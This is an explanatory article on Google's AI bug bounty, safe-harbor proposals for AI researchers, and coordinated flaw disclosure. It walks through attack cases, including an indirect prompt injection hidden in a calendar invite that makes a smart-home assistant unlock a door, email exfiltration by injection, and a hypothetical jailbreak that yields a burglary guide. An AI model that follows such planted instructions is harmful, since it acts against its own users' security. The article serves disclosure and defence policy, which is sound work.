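# Google's AI bug bounty and the debate over disclosing AI flaws

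## What Google's AI bug bounty pays for and what it leaves out

Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) pays outside researchers who find security and abuse problems in the company's AI products, such as the Gemini chatbot and the AI features in Search and Gmail. Google launched it on 6 October 2025, two years after first offering money for bugs specific to generative AI. The programme does not cover jailbreaks, false statements or other harmful output. Since 2024, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre has argued that people who study such problems need legal protection, a place to report them, and bounties that extend beyond security.

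A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay any outsider who is the first to report a problem within the published scope and who gives the company reasonable time to fix it before going public. Google has run one since November 2010. In its general bounty rules, Google invites reports of design errors and coding mistakes that put the secrecy or integrity of users' data at serious risk. Security researchers call such a problem a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit to breach the security of a system or its users. A misplaced street on Google Maps doesn't qualify, because it gives an attacker nothing to exploit. A bug that lets a stranger fetch someone's saved address from a Google site does, and in February 2025 Google priced a good report of one at $13,337.

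It is harder to distinguish mistakes from vulnerabilities in AI products. A large language model, the kind of system behind Gemini, produces text in response to a prompt. The prompt contains the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, and any email, web page or document that the system fetches. The model receives all this as one stretch of text and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only process.

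A jailbreak is a prompt that a user enters to get a model to produce output its rules forbid, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the prompt so that the model departs from the application's purpose. An attacker can do this directly, by typing into the chat window, or indirectly, by planting the instructions in an email or calendar entry that someone else's assistant will later process. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker and may never see the planted text.

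### The 2023 criteria

Google first added AI-specific attacks to its bug bounty on 26 October 2023. Google vice presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced the change in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* and linked it to a pledge that Google and other AI companies had made at the White House that year to advance the discovery of vulnerabilities in AI systems. They wrote that generative AI raised different concerns from ordinary digital security, including unfair bias, manipulation of models and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The bounty did not cover all of these. The criteria that Google (2023) published the same day sort reports by type of attack, and within each type Google paid for some cases and refused others.

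Google's list of eligible flaws begins with prompt attacks. The company offered to pay for injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account or assets, and for injections into any tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect users. It would also pay for extracting a model's hidden opening instructions, but only if they contained sensitive information. It excluded jailbreaks, in which someone uses a product to generate "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and put hallucinations under the same exclusion.

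Training data extraction means getting a model to reproduce examples from its training data word for word. Google paid for extractions that recovered sensitive, non-public text, but not for those that recovered public or harmless text.

Under model manipulation, Google described two ways to covertly corrupt a model. An attacker could exploit a backdoor, so that a particular input reliably triggered behaviour chosen in advance, or tamper with the training data to steer the model's output in a victim's session. In both cases, the output had to be used to change the state of a victim's account or data, so a poisoned model that only told people falsehoods would not have qualified.

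Adversarial perturbation is the use of inputs that produce a consistent but highly unexpected output. Google wanted cases where the error occurs in a security control and an attacker could profit from it. For example, a malware scanner might always pass a doctored file as clean. Google did not pay for a wrong classification with no feasible path to harm. The remaining type, model theft, covered extracting the exact architecture or weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a confidential model, but not making an approximate copy.

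Google could also reward reports of any other behaviour that clearly met its tests for a security or abuse issue. It ruled out problems it already knew about, possible copyright infringement in outputs, and harmful uses that other tools already allow, such as getting an answer to a harmful question when the answer is already online. Despite what that example might suggest, a jailbreak that yielded new and dangerous information probably could not earn a reward, because the exclusion of forbidden content in a user's own session has no exception for novelty.

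These criteria belonged to Google's Abuse VRP, a bounty for reports of product features that people can misuse without breaking into anything. It covered, for example, ways to shift a business's Google Maps rating with masses of fake reviews that Google's systems don't detect. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contains the AI criteria almost unchanged from 2023. Rewards ran from $100 to $13,337, depending on how probable an attack was and how much harm it could do. An attack that scored high on both could earn the maximum, and one that scored medium on both could earn $1,337. A report that scored low on both received only a hall of fame credit.

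### The rules since October 2025

Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, the Google security engineering managers who presented the new programme, acknowledged that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear" to researchers and that there had been confusion over how Google handled AI-related abuse, in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google responded by taking AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and giving them a single set of rules that covers both security and abuse rewards. One panel now reviews each report and pays the highest reward that either the security or the abuse table allows.

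An issue counts as AI-related only if interaction with a language model or other generative system is "an integral part" of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. An ordinary web bug on a page that hosts a chatbot would presumably belong in another Google bounty. Anyone reporting an issue must also verify it themselves and demonstrate a clear threat in plain language.

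Where the 2023 criteria went by technique, the 2025 categories go mostly by what the attack does. There are eight of them. At the top Google put "rogue actions", attacks that modify a victim's account or data with a clear security impact, and it ranks the theft of sensitive data close behind. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the rest of the range:

- extracting a model's parameters
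- persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment
- switching on server-side features without authorisation
- causing a persistent denial of service
- planting HTML code on a Google-branded site so that other users meet a convincing phishing page, with no warning that the content came from a user

The size of a reward depends on the attack and on the product, which Google places in one of three tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier covers AI Studio (a tool for developers who build on Gemini), the coding agent Jules and the non-core Workspace applications. The lowest tier covers other AI integrations in Google products, with certain exceptions.

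Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and up to $10,000 in the lowest. Phishing and model theft earn no more than $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. These are base rewards, and adjustments for a report's quality and novelty can raise the largest payment to $30,000, the figure in most headlines.

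### A smart lock and a jailbreak

According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, Google's example of a rogue action is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home, its smart-home system, unlock a door.

In such an attack, the attacker might send the victim a calendar invitation with an instruction to open the front door hidden in its description. When the victim later asks the assistant what is on today, the assistant fetches the day's events, and the instruction enters the prompt with them. The model fails to separate it from the user's request and issues the command to unlock the door. The victim has typed nothing unusual and may have seen nothing unusual. OODA Loop, a technology news site, mentions an earlier flaw that let a poisoned Google Calendar event open smart shutters and turn off the lights.

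The attack qualifies because an outsider has changed something that belongs to the victim, with an obvious effect on security. Google's general rules allow researchers to test only against their own accounts, so a researcher would have to send the invitation from one test account to another and use their own lock.

Suppose the attack runs through the Gemini app and earns the full flagship base reward of $20,000. In the general rules as they stood in February 2025, Google multiplied rewards by 0.5 for a low-quality report, by 1 for a good one and by 1.5 for an exceptional one, which had to include a root cause analysis and a proposed patch or other mitigation. On that scale:

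- low-quality report: $20,000 × 0.5 = $10,000
- exceptional report: $20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

The upper result matches the $30,000 maximum that Google advertises for the AI VRP. The lower one is less certain because the October programme has a novelty bonus, which the February scale did not. If an exceptional report still earned a 1.5 multiplier for quality alone, adding the novelty bonus would take it past the maximum. So Google must either cap the total or use a narrower scale for quality, which may mean that a weak report loses less than half the reward. The panel also has discretion over the final amount.

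Suppose the same researcher instead gets Gemini to write a guide to breaking into a home with that lock. The output may well break Google's rules, and it might even help a burglar. Google pays nothing for it because no account has changed, no private data has leaked, and only the researcher's own session is involved. Google wants such cases reported through the product's feedback function because it considers a bounty the wrong format for content issues.

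Some press coverage missed this distinction. SecurityWeek reported that "prompt injections, jailbreaks, and alignment issues" were out of scope (an alignment issue being, roughly, a model behaving other than as its developer intends), and Infosecurity Magazine wrote much the same. Taken literally, this would disqualify the unlocked door and another of Google's own examples, an injection that causes an assistant to summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Yet the same SecurityWeek article lists attacks that modify a victim's account among those Google rewards. heise's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* is more accurate. It includes among the qualifying bugs prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account. Google does pay for prompt injection when it leads to one of the listed harms,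 so the exclusion makes sense only for injections that produce nothing but bad text.

### What Google has paid

Google's AI bounties paid little at first. According to Google (2025), the first year brought over 150 reports and over $55,000 in rewards, or about $370 a report, and one report in six led to key improvements. A live hacking event for language model products paid more, with over $87,000 for 35 reports. Google paid almost $12 million across all its bounties in 2024.

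In April 2025 Google held its first live hacking event devoted to AI, an invitation-only event in Tokyo. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or very roughly $5,700 a report. Invited specialists working on chosen targets are not comparable with people who fill in the public form, so the jump in the average reward is weak evidence of how well the ordinary programme paid.

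When Google launched the AI VRP that October, it said it had paid over $430,000 in total for AI-related issues. That total may include money from the Tokyo event, so the two figures can't simply be added. But the rewards Google had reported before Tokyo leave too little room in the total for all $400,000 from the event, so Google may have counted some of the event's rewards separately.

News reports agree on a figure of about $890,000 for 2025 but disagree about what it covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes all of it to the AI VRP. Heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* attributes $390,000 to the AI VRP and uses the larger figure for all AI vulnerabilities that year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the AI VRP. The lower figures seem more plausible because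 the programme had existed for less than three months. If the $890,000 does cover all AI bugs for the year, Google spent about 5% of its bounty money on them. It spent $3.7 million on bugs in the Chrome browser alone.

### Changes in 2026

Google reworked several of its bounties in 2026, but the reports about this mention no changes to the AI VRP's scope or rewards. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google overhauled its Android and Chrome programmes in the spring to favour quality and real-world impact over volume, because AI bug-finding tools had brought a surge of submissions, many of them poor.

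The open-source bounty fared worse. Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google complained in March of AI-generated reports that contained invented explanations of how to trigger a bug, or described real coding errors that no attacker could reach. It demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor vulnerabilities. These changes were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software, saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

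Poireault (2026) notes in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that, during the pause, Google directs open-source vulnerabilities closely linked to its AI products to the AI VRP. Google has also encouraged researchers shut out of the open-source programme to look for bugs that qualify under its other bounties. This may well bring some of the automated reports to the AI VRP too.

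## The 2024 call for a safe harbor for AI researchers

Someone who gets Gemini to write a guide to burglary earns nothing under Google's scope rules and may be breaking Google's terms of service. Other large AI developers had similar terms in 2024. On 5 March of that year, a group of researchers published an open letter asking the developers to promise not to sue or ban people who test AI models in good faith. Good faith here means testing to improve safety or security while taking care to avoid harm. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), a memo with recommendations for the US Congress.

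The signatories compared their position with that of security researchers who look for vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Those researchers could often rely on companies' promises not to sue, clear disclosure norms, and a 2022 US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, while people who studied safety flaws in AI had "few such protections".

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made the full case for a safe harbor in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The paper has 23 authors, most of them at American universities. Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it.

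### What the researchers had experienced

According to the paper, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Companies write such terms to deter malicious users, but the terms make no exception for researchers who enter the same prompts. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or take the researcher to court. Losing an account can also disrupt a researcher's other work, which often depends on it.

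Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions for public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but mentioned none at Google. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check them. They described only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who had found that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen without warning and kept the subscription fees. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users that if they knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

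The paper also describes less visible effects. Some researchers shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, or studied tamer problems than they otherwise would have. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and test on their own computer, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax.

These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which the paper calls "an imperfect sample". Everyone in it had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out people who stayed away because they feared legal trouble or had no access to the models. The sample may therefore understate how many people the terms deter, but it contains little direct evidence that the terms keep anyone out of the field altogether. This lack of evidence caused trouble for the researchers later in 2024.

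### The legal safe harbor

The first commitment that Longpre and colleagues propose is a legal safe harbor. A company would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, its published rules for testing and reporting. The promise has four clauses:

- The company will not bring claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.
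- It considers the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This law allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have, and a developer might argue that a jailbreak does the latter.
- It waives any terms of use that would prohibit the research, but only for the purpose of that research.
- If someone else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

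The protection would cover every kind of output that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous instructions, as well as security holes. According to the paper, the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question in their existing policies.

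A company can waive only its own civil claims, but some violations of both statutes are crimes, and it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Knowingly getting a model to produce certain content, especially images and video, can also be illegal whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommended that governments issue guidelines and, where appropriate, their own protections for safe red teaming of illegal content.

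### The technical safe harbor

A researcher whom nobody sues can still lose an account. The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, is a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. Under its four clauses, the company would:

- not limit research on the ground that it may be against the company's interests
- run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals
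- offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse
- reinstate accounts if it turns out to have penalised good-faith research

The paper outlines two ways to do this. In the first, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who gets access. Each body would receive its own access keys, authorise its own researchers, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

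Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance. If the company's systems then flagged an account, staff would look up the registration and check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the violations matched the plan, and whether there was evidence that the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a deadline of, for example, 30 days.

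In return, researchers would test only the systems that the company's policy covers. They would report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for as long as publication would be illegal. They could not disrupt systems, harm users or deliberately access other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

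If Google had made both commitments, the researcher with the burglary guide could report the jailbreak, wait 90 days and publish, and Google could not sue over the breach of its terms. Google would also have to restore the researcher's account if it had suspended it for the test, but it would still not owe a bounty.

### Could bad actors claim the protection?

Longpre and colleagues argue that someone caught extracting bomb-making instructions could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher. Protection under a safe harbor would depend on the person's conduct, which a court or reviewer would judge afterwards. It would not cover anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules, so malicious users would face the same legal risk as before. The argument comes from a 2022 proposal by Abdo and colleagues for a safe harbor for research on social media platforms.

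Reviewing a researcher's conduct after the fact works well for lawsuits, since courts already do this. It works less well for account suspensions, which may be meant to stop harm in progress. By the time anyone reviews the case, a bad actor may already have the harmful instructions. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is telling researchers from bad actors. Advance registration deals with much of this difficulty, because the company could still suspend any flagged account that wasn't registered. But it also narrows the protection, since an independent artist such as Southen, whom the paper lists without an institution, might not qualify.

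Klyman and colleagues write in their memo that safety testing brings no additional risk because foreign adversaries would find the same flaws anyway. That seems too strong, since a published jailbreak can reach people who would never have found it themselves. The longer paper is more cautious and calls for more engagement with counterarguments and for empirical work on the trade-offs.

### What seven developers offered

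Longpre and colleagues also compared seven developers' policies as of early 2024. The table below shows some of their findings and the suspensions they knew of.

| Developer | Bug bounty | Legal safe harbor | Appeals process | Known suspensions of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partial: security and some safety research | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | None | No | None mentioned |
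| Anthropic | No | Partial: security only, at its own discretion | No | Yes |
| Inflection | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Partial: security and privacy only, at its own discretion | No | None mentioned |
| Midjourney | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Partial: allows stress testing, without an explicit legal promise | No | None mentioned |

The paper is inconsistent about whether Google has a safe harbor. Its comparison lists Google as having a bounty but no safe harbor, while its text names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta as companies that "have bug bounties, and even safe harbors". The letter's announcement on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also credits Google with legal protections for security research.

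The sentence in the paper is probably a loose summary of what the four companies offered between them, since it doesn't fit Anthropic either, which has a partial safe harbor and no bounty in the comparison. Different definitions are a less likely explanation, because Anthropic and Meta received half marks for promises that covered only security research. Full marks required broader protection, but Google should have received a half mark too if it had made such a promise.

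Google's own rules support the comparison. As of February 2025, its general bounty rules contained no promise not to sue and required that testing "must not violate any law". They advised researchers to test from a separate account, because Google could not guarantee to restore an account it disabled as a result of testing. The rules may have offered some implied protection, since a company that publicly invites people to test its services might struggle to call that testing unauthorised. But the invitation was for technical vulnerabilities, which left out people who study jailbreaks. These rules predate the AI VRP, whose own terms may promise more.

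Google had suggested a broader approach in June 2023, when it committed to expanding its bounties to reward research "around AI safety and security".

### OpenAI's change and the copyright petition

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal in late January 2024, before the letter was public, by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any of the seven came to a full legal safe harbor, though they found it unclear which activities it protected.

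According to Klyman and colleagues, several other companies had indicated by June 2024 that they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. The researchers attributed this partly to cautious legal teams. In a memo, they urged Congress to write a safe harbor for AI research into law and to extend a Defense Department bug bounty to unsafe model behaviour.

Meanwhile, researchers sought an exemption from section 1201. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Supporters must show that the section's ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of copyrighted works over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024).

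Jonathan Weiss had petitioned in 2023 for an exemption covering research into bias in generative AI. An advocacy group called the Hacking Policy Council (HPC) and a group of academics, some of whom had co-written the safe harbor paper, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well. In an August 2024 letter, HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited the open letter's many signatories as a sign that the lack of legal protection was likely to discourage research.

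Industry groups opposed the petition. Two groups that work on DVD and Blu-ray copy protection feared that it might apply to any disc player with AI in it. Opponents also argued that the researchers' real obstacle was the platforms' terms of service, which the Copyright Office cannot set aside.

The Register largely agreed with this second point. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research important and probably non-infringing, but recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 did not seem to prohibit the conduct in question. She considered three barriers:

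- **Accounts.** Researchers who open a new account after a ban still log in with valid credentials, and most district courts that have considered the matter hold that this is not circumvention.
- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers who space out their requests are mostly complying with the limit, and switching internet addresses did not appear to count as circumvention either.
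- **Guardrails.** A model seems to process a jailbreak prompt in the same way as any other prompt, so the prompt does not disable or bypass an access control in the legal sense.

The Register also used the safe harbor paper against its authors, quoting its statement that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" to support her view that the platforms' control was the problem. She found no specific example in the paper of research that section 1201 had deterred. Researchers had tested jailbreaks on several commercial chatbots, including Google's Bard, without reporting any incident. Even Southen had completed the Midjourney project by opening two more accounts, which Midjourney also banned.

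The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It agreed with her about accounts and rate limits, but argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden opening instructions counts as circumvention. It also gave more weight than she did to researchers' reports of being deterred. The Librarian nevertheless adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The rule took effect on 28 October 2024 for three years. The Register invited researchers to return in the next round if they could show harm from section 1201.

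Although the exemption was refused, the researchers gained an official opinion that jailbreaking probably does not violate section 1201. The Register also warned that an exemption might wrongly suggest that it does. However, her opinion rested on what she called a thin record, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the platforms' terms still applied. Klyman and colleagues had already written that a copyright exemption alone would not be enough. The decision arguably strengthens the case for the technical safe harbor, since account suspensions were the best-documented harm in the record.

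### HackerOne's framework

Longpre and others repeated the request for safe harbors in their 2025 proposals on flaw disclosure. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, had supported the copyright petition. In January 2026 it published a standard safe-harbor promise that its customers can adopt.

HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, whose adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if third parties sue them over authorised work. These commitments cover only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. The scheme closely resembles the 2024 legal safe harbor, but HackerOne did not mention an appeals process or a duty to reinstate accounts in its announcement.

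HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the Justice Department's 2022 policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A company's promise cannot fill that gap in criminal law, though a statement that it authorised the research might help a defendant.

It is unclear which companies have adopted the framework. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but the announcement names none. It ends with a list of HackerOne's customers in general, which includes Anthropic. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. Google takes bug reports through its own website, so the framework would not automatically cover its main bounties.

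### Evaluators chosen by the company

The leading developers have done more to give selected outsiders access than to protect those who work uninvited. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

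In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Their access is limited to an agreed scope, but they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

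Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agreed that it did not meet the pledge, but praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

Embedded evaluators can examine things the public can't, such as a model in training or one that only employees use. Longpre and colleagues accepted in 2024 that rigorous testing often requires such deep access, but they objected that a company that invites testers may favour people it knows or whose values it shares. A safe harbor offers far shallower access to far more people, including critics a company would never invite, so neither arrangement can replace the other. METR's presence inside OpenAI doesn't protect a student who jailbreaks ChatGPT at home. The student's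 protection still depends on how OpenAI interprets "academic model safety research".

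## The 2025 flaw disclosure proposals and the dispute over security-only bounties

A safe harbor protects researchers from lawsuits and bans, but it doesn't give them anywhere to send what they find. In March 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a reporting system to go with a safe harbor. The system covers flaws, a broader category than vulnerabilities. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. The burglary guide that a user coaxes out of Gemini would count as a flaw.

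*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the paper and lists the 24 organisations whose affiliates helped write it. They include Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and its competitor Bugcrowd, but that doesn't mean Google endorsed the proposals. The paper criticises security-only bounties in general rather than the AI VRP, which Google launched seven months later.

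According to Longpre and Appel, researchers often don't know what to report, when, or to whom. Many keep quiet, and others tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. The announcement gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how many flaws go unreported.

### An earlier proposal

A year earlier, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee had proposed a similar system in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). They started from coordinated disclosure, the software industry's practice of reporting a problem privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed delay. They argued that this practice would need changes for AI because biased or harmful output often falls outside the accepted definition of a vulnerability, and because everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. For example, a report that a spam filter missed one email, or even thousands, gives the developer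 little information. A report that describes an easy way to get past the filter is far more useful.

Under their scheme, a developer would publish a detailed account of a model's purpose and known limits. A researcher would then submit sample prompts with outputs that contradict that account. The developer could reject the report as out of scope, or because the samples gave a skewed picture of the model. But the researcher could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data before deciding. Cattell and colleagues wanted the panel because the developer may be the only party able to verify a flaw, and shouldn't also make the final decision on whether it exists. They planned a trial at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference.

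Longpre and Appel's announcement doesn't include an appeals panel. It concentrates instead on what should happen when one flaw affects many companies.

### From discovery to publication

A jailbreak that makes Gemini write a burglary guide may also work on other companies' chatbots. Longpre and Appel call such a flaw transferable, meaning that similar systems often share it.

The researcher would first fill in a standard AI Flaw Report, which identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy that the output breaks, and includes tags that help developers decide what to fix first. Because this flaw concerns a model's output, the report should also state how often the prompt works. For example, in 100 attempts on each chatbot, the prompt might produce a usable guide 30 times on Gemini, 12 times on the second chatbot and 4 times on the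 third. *FLARE-AI* (2026) has since presented a system for filing reports on AI flaws.

Each developer would run a flaw disclosure program with a submission form and a published policy. The policy would cover a broad range of flaws, set rules for testing, and offer a safe harbor to anyone who followed them. A researcher could stay anonymous and still discuss the flaw with the developer's staff as the staff reproduced and fixed it. Longpre and Appel note that many companies offer only an email address, which doesn't support this. They also recommend flaw bounties, which would pay for safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones.

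The researcher could send the report to a Disclosure Coordination Center instead of contacting three companies separately. The Center would pass it to the three developers and to others who could help, such as government agencies and companies that host the models or build apps on them. Publishing immediately would give the jailbreak to people who might misuse it, so the Center would set a delay. If one developer finished in a month and another asked for more time, the Center would help decide whether to extend the delay. The report would become public after the delay ended.

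Cattell and colleagues cite a case in which researchers disclosed a flaw without a Center. In 2023 a team that included Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce its training data. They told OpenAI privately, waited the usual 90 days and then published. If a flaw affected three developers, a researcher would have to negotiate three deadlines, and an early announcement by one company could expose the other two.

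The announcement doesn't explain who would run or pay for the Center, and it gives the Center no power to make a company fix anything. The more companies receive a working jailbreak, the more likely it is to leak before they have all fixed it.

Some of the proposals' supporters have a commercial interest in them. HackerOne and Bugcrowd both sell services that developers would need if they adopted the proposals. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets argue that AI companies should adopt a "default to disclosure" approach, and cite a flaw bounty that HackerOne supported at Anthropic. Bugcrowd's co-author calls the Center "a brilliant idea" and suggests that platforms like Bugcrowd could supply the reporting forms.

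### The argument against security-only bounties

Longpre and Appel address security-only bounties in only one sentence, writing that developers often restrict their bounties to security flaws and should consider including safety and trustworthiness. Their other points can support a fuller argument, though they don't make it themselves.

The first criticism of security-only bounties in the 2025 flaw disclosure proposals is that paying only for security problems gives researchers no financial reason to look for jailbreaks or report them.

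Legal protection probably often has the same limits, as Anthropic's and Meta's promises not to sue did in 2024. Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026, a more recent example, excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks researchers to email such findings to a separate address. Its legal promise covers people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities in accordance with this Policy" and test solely to find a vulnerability, so someone who reports a jailbreak by email can't be sure that the promise applies.

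Longpre and Appel argue that a report to one company fails to reach others with the same flaw, but this is a problem with every bounty that a single company runs, including a broad one. If Google began paying for jailbreaks tomorrow, the other two developers in the example still wouldn't learn of the flaw unless Google or the researcher told them. Bounty rules can also make it harder to tell other companies. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until it gives written permission, yet it leaves them free to report similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services. When a flaw is transferable, it is hard to report it to another company without breaking the first rule, because the report may reveal the flaw in Anthropic's product.

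The remaining step is to measure how often the flaw appears. One successful reproduction can be enough for a software bug, which often appears every time someone follows the right steps, but a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the burglary prompt works on the third chatbot in 4% of attempts, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it work (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66) and may reject a valid report. A reviewer who sees it work once can't tell whether it works rarely or reliably.

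Longpre and Appel recommend frequency figures for this reason, and Cattell and colleagues write that AI flaws must meet a statistical threshold. Security bounties can require such figures, so the need for them would be a weak objection to these bounties, and neither group raises it as one. OpenAI (2026) set such a requirement in its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March. An injection that hijacks a user's AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf, must work at least 50% of the time.

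*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls that threshold far too high because an attack that rarely succeeds can still cause substantial damage. The objection seems right, since an injection that works 10% of the time and reaches 1,000 people's agents will hijack about 100 of them. OpenAI probably chose the threshold because it is easy to check, rather than as a measure of harm.

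### Google's reasons

Google says, in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, that the bounty exists to get security and abuse problems reported directly to the company and to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for those reports. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that content problems call for "long-term, model-wide safety training". Such training presumably relies on patterns across many reports, so Google would struggle to tell which report led to a fix or to pay its sender quickly. They also prefer in-product feedback because it records details that Google's safety teams need, such as the user's context and the model version.

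OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for excluding safety issues from its bounty, writing that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechTarget.

These reasons apply to a lot of harmful output. If Gemini gives one user bad advice, the answer matters mainly as one example among many, like the email that slipped past the spam filter, and a feedback button suits it well. The reasons apply less well to a reproducible jailbreak. The researcher with the burglary prompt has already done some of the analysis by finding a method and measuring how often it works. Google also wouldn't have to wait for a fix before paying. Under its 2023 criteria, it offered rewards for reports it found valid, without requiring a fix to be ready.

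The point about metadata is weaker. A Flaw Report would also record the system and the time of the test, and the form would fill in some fields automatically, but Google could add the same details to a bounty report.

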